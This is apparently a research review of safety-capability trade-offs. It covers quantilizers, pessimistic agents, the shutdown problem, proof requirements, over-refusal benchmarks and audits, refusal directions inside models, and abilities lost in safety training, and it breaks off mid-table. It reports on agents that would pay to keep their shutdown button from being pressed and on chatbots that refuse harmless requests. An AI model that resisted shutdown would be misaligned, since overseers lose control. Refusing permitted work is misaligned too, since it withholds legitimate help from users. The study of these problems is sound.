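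The reply is more convincing for small jobs than for large ones. A cleaning robot needs little power. An agent that runs a drug research program needs money, computing and influence over people's work, and the penalty would count these as gains in power whatever their purpose. The designer then faces Shah's dilemma again and must either block the program or exempt some kinds of power and decide which ones are safe. Grid puzzles with a crate or a vase cannot show how many valuable jobs need little power and how many need a lot.

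### Quantilizers

Another approach leaves the objective alone and limits how hard the agent pursues it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why this could help. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If the agent has learned the first three values perfectly but rates the crash at 1.0, it will choose the crash, because it picks the setting it rates highest.

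A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as the things a human worker might do, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it behaves like the worker, and as *q* approaches zero it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action in the set.

This guarantees a limit on expected harm, including harms that nobody has listed. Picking from the top fraction *q* of actions makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behavior. If a worker causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a quantilizer based on that worker with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

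The drawback is that a tighter bound makes the results more ordinary. Suppose the worker's results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the average is 50. The average for the top fraction *q* is then 100 − 50*q*.

| *q* | Average result | Most disasters per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 |

A user who needs an average score of 80 can't have a guarantee better than 2.5 disasters per million. If a regulator requires a guarantee of 2 per million, capability collapses for that user. Usefulness falls gradually here, rather than suddenly as it does with the impact penalty. No other way of choosing from the same actions gives a higher average score with the same guarantee. If the guarantee is to cover every possible harm, no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, and making the top-scoring actions as likely as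 this limit allows gives the highest average score.

The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If an agent makes six decisions in a row with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely as it would be under ordinary behavior. A designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, but then it can only choose among plans that ordinary behavior might produce, and the best 1% of a worker's plans for curing cancer would probably not include a cure.

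Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more hopeful argument for limited agents. They describe conditions under which an agent with a fixed objective that rewards only outcomes will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. A robot that knows nothing, by contrast, will fall over and lie there, which they call "useless but benign." They prove that, under their assumptions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so a safe agent doesn't have to be useless. A designer would still have to find the right amount, as with λ.

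### Agents that ask when unsure

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent gathers models of how the world might work, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. If a mentor, such as a human expert, might do better than the best of these plans, the agent can let the mentor decide.

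Suppose an agent has three models with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. They predict that a plan will earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0 respectively, and the mentor would earn 0.5. At a level of 95%, the agent considers only the first two models. The worst result is 0.8, so it carries out the plan. At 99%, it must also consider the third model. The worst result is then 0, so in this simplified version the agent hands over to the mentor. As with λ, a small increase in caution can leave the agent contributing nothing of its own.

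Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids permanent idleness by learning from watching a mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. They also prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls toward zero. These are strong results for both safety and usefulness, but they assume an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power and a correct model among those it considers. The second result also applies only in the long run, and until then the agent may be only as useful as the mentor's time allows.

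During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, a backlog of confirmation requests delayed Waymo's driverless cars and added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, which caused a sudden rise in requests. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could act more decisively.

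Cohen and Hutter's agent always has a mentor available, but Waymo's cars shared a limited supply of help, and the same outage made many of them unsure at once. A system that rarely asks for help on average can still stop working when many requests arrive together.

### Agents that allow shutdown

An agent that people can always switch off seems to need less caution in its objective. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out the difficulty of designing one. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent with no goals easily meets the first two conditions, but it is useless.

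Thornley proved three theorems about agents that meet, or try to meet, all three conditions. They suggest that an agent with some innocent-looking properties will often try to control the shutdown button, even if it has to give up some reward to do so. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down. It would give up almost 6 to keep the button from being pressed. Its designers could make the two outcomes equal by adding 6 to its reward for being shut down. But if it then finds a way to earn 11 by running, it again has a reason to protect itself. A useful agent must notice small differences between outcomes, so it will rarely value running and being shut down exactly equally.

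Patience strengthens an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. A patient agent accepts losses now for benefits later, which is what people want from an agent that manages a long project. But it will also give up more now to control whether it is still running later. An impatient agent would resist shutdown less but would plan badly.

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would prefer better results to worse ones when the running time is the same, but it would have no preference between outcomes with different running times. This differs from valuing them equally, because an agent that valued two outcomes equally would prefer either one if a coin were added to it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after the coin was added, so it has no reason to pay for a longer run.

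In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. Simple agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated the same running time within a series of runs. The agents learned to choose between running times almost at random but still collected nearly as many coins as each running time allowed. Agents with an ordinary reward usually settled on one running time.

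In these tests, then, the agents lost very little usefulness by being willing to shut down. The theorems do not rule this out, because the new agents lack one of the properties that the theorems assume. But Thornley needs further assumptions to show that an agent that chooses at random between running times will also refuse to give anything up for a longer one. The grid worlds also contained no people who might press the button for a reason, and no long projects that a shutdown would ruin.

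### Demands for proof

A regulator could also cause a capability collapse by requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that this requirement is impossible to meet for highly capable AI, because society will tolerate fewer failures as systems become more powerful, while checking for failures will eventually require more computation than any computer could perform. The remaining options would be to limit capability, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or invent a different approach to safety.

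The main argument about checking uses a known hard problem in logic, which is to decide whether a formula with *m* yes-or-no variables is true for all 2^*m* combinations of inputs. Yao turns the formula into an AI system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false, so the system is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. A fast method for checking any AI system would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

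This argument is sound for a checker that has to give the right answer for every system, but a developer has to check only one system and can design it to be easy to check. A chatbot that always gives the same harmless reply takes no effort to verify, although nobody would want it. Engineers have also verified hardware and software for decades, as Yao acknowledges, even though the general problem is just as hard. A fast checker that never approves an unsafe system must fail to approve some safe ones. Capability collapses only if the checker can't approve any useful system, which the hardness result does not show.

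Yao's proof also applies only when the permitted share of unsafe input combinations is below 1 in 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of binary inputs. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion from powerful systems. With 29 inputs, the proof covers that limit, but a computer can try all of the roughly 537 million combinations. With 30 or more, the limit is too loose for the proof to apply. Yao claims that a fixed limit like this becomes impossible to check as systems get more complex, but the proof covers fewer such limits as *m* grows.

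A tester can check whether a system's failure rate is below one in a billion without trying every input. If the system passes all of about three billion randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below that limit, however many possible inputs there are. At the rate of 1,000 decisions per second that Yao uses in another calculation, the tests would take about 35 days.

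Yao makes a good point in reply: random tests reveal little about a system that looks for rare situations. A capable agent might find the one loophole that testers missed, or behave well only during tests. An attacker might also search for the loophole. This is a serious reason to distrust average results, but it doesn't depend on the logic problem. It also doesn't show that any particular system has such a loophole, or that its developers couldn't remove it.

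Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap*, that safe systems make up exactly zero percent of a neural network's possible settings even when "safe" includes a margin for error, is wrong as stated. The proof relies on every safe setting having unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, but also on the safety margin changing smoothly as the settings change. If a system has more than the required margin, all settings close enough to it must then be safe too, and together they make up more than zero percent. In Yao's own experiment, the share was also above zero, with 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372%) meeting the safety threshold. Safe systems may well be rare among random ones, as are systems that can add two numbers, but developers don't choose settings at random.

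The more serious obstacle to proof, which Yao raises separately, is that a proof needs an exact statement of the rule, and nobody has written one for a rule such as "don't manipulate humans." Faster checking would not help with that. A regulator who demanded proof of such a rule today would therefore rule out every capable chatbot. Engineers can state a narrower rule exactly, such as that an agent must never delete a file without permission, and they can enforce it in the software around the model without proving anything about the model itself.

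## Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, so it can become less useful even without an overcautious objective. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives a Llama 2 model's reply to someone who wanted to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. The model refused to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process."

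### How harmless words become triggers

*Llama 2* (2023) describes the safety training of the model Meta released that July. Meta gathered prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, paired them with safe replies, and trained the model to imitate those replies. It also trained a second model to score the safety of answers and used the scores in further training. Finally, it generated replies with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, then trained the model to reply the same way without the instruction.

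The examples used to train refusals don't mark which part of a request is dangerous. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) discuss a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Training links the refusal to the whole request, including harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video," which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. The model may then refuse harmless requests for help with a video.

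In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on a mix of ordinary instructions and refusals of the harmful originals, it refused 71.4%. GPT-4o also reworded the requests to be progressively less like the originals, and the model refused 45.4% of the least similar versions. Similarity to the training examples clearly matters, but the model had probably also learned to refuse more in general, since 45.4% is still high.

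*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that a small, carefully designed set of safety examples made models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests. The developers of the Brazilian-Portuguese model had the same problem when refusal examples crowded out general ones.

### Refusal inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. To find the part linked to refusal, researchers average the activations for requests that the model should refuse, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *r*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can add it while the model is running:

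new activation = old activation + α × *r*

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding a single direction to chat models' internal activations made them refuse harmless instructions. The number α sets how strongly the direction is added.

Later studies found that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of test prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds different directions for the two kinds of refusal. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The effect was large in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

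*Minionese* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, a harmless request could trigger a refusal even when the model does not represent it as harmful. Xue and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the harmless requests their model refused had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the requests it answered did.

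### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly changing the harmless ones, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed to catch models that answer everything, which would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. The researchers read every reply themselves.

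| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, halved its refusals of harmless prompts, but the results were erratic. The model explained how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but would not help someone beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training,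 but could not check because Meta had not published the training data.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of these prompts, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder ones. A model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests and rewrote each one as five prompts that should be safe but might still be refused. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, along with 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

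Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Many models therefore became safer largely by refusing more of everything. Adding an instruction to be helpful and safe also increased both kinds of refusal, but by amounts that differed widely between models. With the instruction, one version of GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

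Refusal rates on the hard prompts overstate how often people run into refusals, because Cui and colleagues kept only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. It is also debatable whether some of the prompts are harmless. One asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them, and a model that refuses it may be applying a stricter standard rather than misreading the request.

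### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They used OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about demographic groups, and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Two of the audited models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also served as judges and sorted each reply into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

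| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

The Qwen 2.5 models do well at both answering harmless prompts and avoiding harmful answers. The 72B version, which is not in the table, refused 0.32% of harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers. Qwen 2.5 32B matches or beats every other model in the table on both measures, except Mistral 7B, which refused slightly fewer harmless prompts but often gave harmful answers. Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, since Airavata, a model from India, refused often and still gave harmful answers.

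Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.03 between how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they give harmful answers, and conclude that the two are essentially unrelated. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers, though with so few models this could be chance.

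The audit's sample also helps explain why Cui and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off. It includes many small models from developers around the world, and a poorly trained model can do badly on both measures. The audit also counts a reply that safely corrects a harmful premise as a success, whereas OR-Bench's correlation is based on refusals alone.

The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the figures for harmful answers. The two judging models' results had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. In one of the demographic sets, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts according to one judging model and 1.12% according to the other. The audit left out commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o, whose parameters are not public.

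An average refusal rate doesn't show who is affected most. In the same set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to answer a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory.

### Worse answers in other languages

Refusal counts also leave out answers that safety training has made less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in six languages. Because a model may just be worse at Thai than at English, they compared each of four safety-trained models with a copy of itself that no longer had its refusal behavior, rather than only comparing answers across languages. Both versions answered the same 300 harmless but alarming-looking prompts in each language. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more useful, and the "safety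 cost" is the share of comparisons that the copy won.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in five other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

The word "cost" is misleading here because the safety-trained Gemma beat its copy in English and, on average, in the other languages (a score of 50% means that neither version was better on balance). The copies also did slightly worse on most ordinary tests, so changing them probably caused some damage. The differences between languages are more informative than the scores themselves. Gemma's lead over its copy was much smaller outside English, which suggests that its safety training was less well adjusted there.

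The gaps for Gemma and Qwen 2.5 are fairly robust. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gaps shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary prompts unrelated to safety, they fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen 2.5. But gaps in two of four models are not enough to support the paper's broad claim that non-English users consistently fare worse.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's reversed gap to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English. Their safety test gives limited support for this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of dangerous prompts in English and 3.5% to 10.2% in the other languages.

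On the hardest prompts, refusals explain most of the gap between languages. Gemma's safety cost there was 30 points higher in Vietnamese than in English, and the extra refusals that came with safety training were 31 points higher. On the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, however, Gemma's safety cost was 25.5 points higher in Korean than in English, while the extra refusals were only 5 points higher. Most of that gap came from worse answers. GPT-4.1 sorted the judge's reasons in cases where both versions answered, and the most common were that the better answer had more practical detail or covered more of the topic. In one example, both versions explained how to test security cameras, but only the copy mentioned checking connected alarms and recording the results, a difference that counting refusals would miss.

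### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older safety training gave a model two choices: answer in full or refuse. That works badly for dual-use requests, which a model could often answer safely in outline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, an answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In further training, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

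reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work, and the reward for a response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the highest reward, 0.6. Multiplication prevents helpfulness from making up for a complete lack of safety. A weighted sum could allow that. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the full instructions would score 0.80 and the overview 0.68.

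OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and the other with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward gave safer answers to dual-use prompts. Its safe answers were also rated slightly more helpful than the other model's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's.

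The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and an answer with safety advice a higher one. A politer refusal therefore counts as more helpful even though the user still doesn't get what they asked for. The small gains on harmless and dual-use prompts are better evidence. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a field where refusals are especially harmful, the improvement was more substantial: helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

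*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more modest change that leaves the decision to refuse in place but steers the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives. These refusals may be more pleasant to read, but they won't help someone whose harmless request the model should have answered.

### Better examples and better reasons

Xue and colleagues tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests by changing the training data. They removed the harmful parts of the requests in the refusal examples and trained the model to answer what was left. This taught it that the same phrases could also appear in harmless requests. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions.

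Safety training with the general instructions made the Llama 3 model refuse 95.8% of grade-school math problems and 99.1% of harmless database questions, which would be a capability collapse for almost any user. With the matched examples, it refused 1.0% of the math problems and 5.4% of the database questions. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from 99.9% to 59.2%.

The improvement made the model somewhat less safe. On one set of harmful prompts, it failed to refuse 8.0%, compared with 1.4% after training with the general instructions and 85.7% before any safety training. It also refused more harmless requests on every test than it had before safety training. But the 248 well-chosen examples improved usefulness far more than 22,000 general ones did, so a poor choice of data caused much of the original loss.

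The training method matters too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models in three ways on largely the same safety requests. One method had the model imitate good replies. Another added written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful, and the last taught the model to prefer good replies to bad ones. These are the shares of XSTest's harmless prompts that each version refused:

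| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to imitation reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma. It also made Gemma safer. The version with reasoning gave harmful answers about a quarter as often as the version without it on one of the study's two safety tests, and somewhat less often on the other.

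The rates are approximate because Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Röttger and colleagues found that this method miscounts some replies. For example, when someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster," and the search counted this as a refusal.

Developers have also changed the written principles they use to guide their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude counts unhelpfulness as a real downside, although safety and ethics still take priority when they conflict with helpfulness. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It now puts faithfulness to human intent first, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. These documents state what the developers want, and only tests can show whether the models refuse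 fewer harmless requests as a result.

### A fault of method or a fixed price?

Over-refusal has fallen sharply between some generations of models. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard but harmless prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. The rate fell from 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also much safer than its predecessor.

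Some of the drop in over-refusal came from lower safety. The last version of GPT-3.5 that Cui and colleagues tested refused only 12.7% of the hard but harmless prompts, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. GPT-4 models were much safer at about the same rate of over-refusal, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. The results for Qwen 2.5, and for Gemma after training with reasoning, also suggest this. The refusal to kill a Python process came from the training method, and better training can correct it.

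Dual-use requests are different because a model that sees only a question about snake venom has to treat the pharmacologist and the poisoner alike. If the model judges its answer instead of the request, it can give both an outline, but the pharmacologist may need the details it leaves out. Better training can reduce this loss by teaching the model to judge more accurately which details are dangerous. Eliminating the loss would also require reliable information about who is asking.

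## Abilities lost as a side effect of safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks it still attempts. At each small step of training, software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the model's errors on a batch of examples, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that reduces those errors fastest. The model uses the same parameters for arithmetic and translation, so a step calculated only from refusal examples can make it worse at both.

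Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit removes one math error per thousand problems, and changing the second has no effect on math. If safety training lowers the first by three units and raises the second by four because that improves safety fastest, the model will make about three more math errors per thousand problems, even though none of the training examples involved math.

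Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compare the loss of abilities during safety training to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They caution that forgetting is only one source of lost ability. Poorly chosen data, over-refusal and benchmark quirks can also lower scores.

### The penalty for drifting

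Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving away from its original version:

score = reward − β × drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each of the new model's answers by that answer's probability under the original model, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. The number β sets how much weight drift is given.

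*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the model that scores highest on reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 20% of the time, and training rewards refusal with 1 and any other answer with 0. The highest-scoring model refuses 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when it is 0.5 and 97% when it is 0.2. A strong penalty therefore preserves the model's abilities partly by preserving its unsafe behavior.

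Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty also limits the size of the change without removing the part that does the damage. In the two-parameter example, it would shrink both changes, including the one that doesn't harm math. And if a developer calculates drift only on dangerous requests, the penalty will not reflect changes in how the model does math.

### Early losses and repairs

Training InstructGPT to produce answers people liked made it worse at reading comprehension, everyday inference and translation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reversed most of these losses by mixing in updates that trained the model to keep predicting the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. People liked its answers as much as before.

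The training also improved some abilities. On tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Larger models seemed to lose less ability from safety training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models got worse on many standard tests after it, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at answering test questions without worked examples.

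Another repair is to average a model's parameters from before and after training. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Yong Lin and colleagues, who found that averaging gave the best trade-off. They also tried averaging in different proportions in different layers, the network's successive stages of processing.

### The "Safety Tax" experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. It tested s1.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and LIMO, all built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

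The experiment compared two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In the first, DirectRefusal, every dangerous request is paired with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In the second, SafeChain, each refusal follows a long passage of reasoning about the request. The models were trained on one set or the other for five passes. Training s1.1 took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

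The accuracy tests were AIME24 (competition math), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (a broader set of math problems). For safety, the researchers gave each model 1,000 dangerous prompts and had another model judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
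| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made a Qwen model far more accurate and far more harmful. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed almost all the harmful answers, but lowered accuracy below its level before reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain instead halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

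Suppose a customer will accept harmful answers to at most 10% of these prompts and needs an average accuracy of at least 50%. Only the DirectRefusal version is safe enough, but it is not accurate enough, so capability has collapsed. If the customer instead accepted harmful answers to up to 20% of the prompts and an average accuracy as low as 40%, only the original Qwen model would qualify, and the reasoning training would have been wasted.

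The other two models also lost accuracy, by amounts that varied a lot:

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA with DirectRefusal | GPQA with SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful with DirectRefusal | Harmful with SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

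For LIMO, SafeChain was a waste. It cost 8 points of accuracy and made the model no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't establish that, because it tested only imitation of 1,000 examples, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. DirectRefusal also taught the models to think in a single short sentence, so they may have learned to cut their reasoning short on math problems too. That would be a side effect of brevity more than of safety. Training on 1,000 equally short but harmless examples would have shown how much of the loss came from brevity.

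Accuracy scores also count refusals as wrong answers. The safety-trained Llama 3 that refused nearly all grade-school math problems would have scored very low on a math test, even if it could still solve them.

The measure of harm is also debatable. One prompt asked for "the f word" in Spanish, which a language student might want to know. The original s1.1 answered correctly, and the judging model marked the answer as offensive. After SafeChain training, s1.1 wrongly replied that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with *f*, and the judging model marked that answer as offensive too.

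### Safety examples in the model's own words

DeepSeek lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled what DeepSeek already produced. However, DeepSeek's harmful answers also fell less than those of s1.1. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly conjectures that models lose reasoning ability because other models or people wrote the safety examples.

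Results in *ThinkSafe* (2026) fit this explanation. Training Qwen3 8B on safety examples it had generated itself cut its average harmfulness from 19.6% to 4.5%, while its reasoning scores stayed close to the original or rose. SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score of the smallest Qwen3 model from 45.0% to 39.9%. DirectRefusal lowered it to 40.6% and made the model refuse 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

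### Removing the harmful part of each update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that protects chosen abilities during safety training. In the two-parameter example, it would cancel the change to the first parameter and keep the change to the second, so math would not suffer but safety would improve more slowly. A training step changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on safety, so the two changes contribute 3² = 9 and 4² = 16 units of safety improvement. Without the first change, the step would improve safety by 16 units instead of 25.

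Nobody can tell by looking which of a model's billions of parameters matter for an ability, so the method uses about 200 ordinary examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones to calculate the direction of change that would most improve the model on each. It then uses gradient projection to remove any movement along those two directions from the safety update. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them regularly.

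The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two written answers. The table compares plain DPO on Llama with four ways of protecting the model's abilities. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Version of Llama | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | General knowledge | Short factual questions |
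|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 67.3% | 71.1% | 1.9% |
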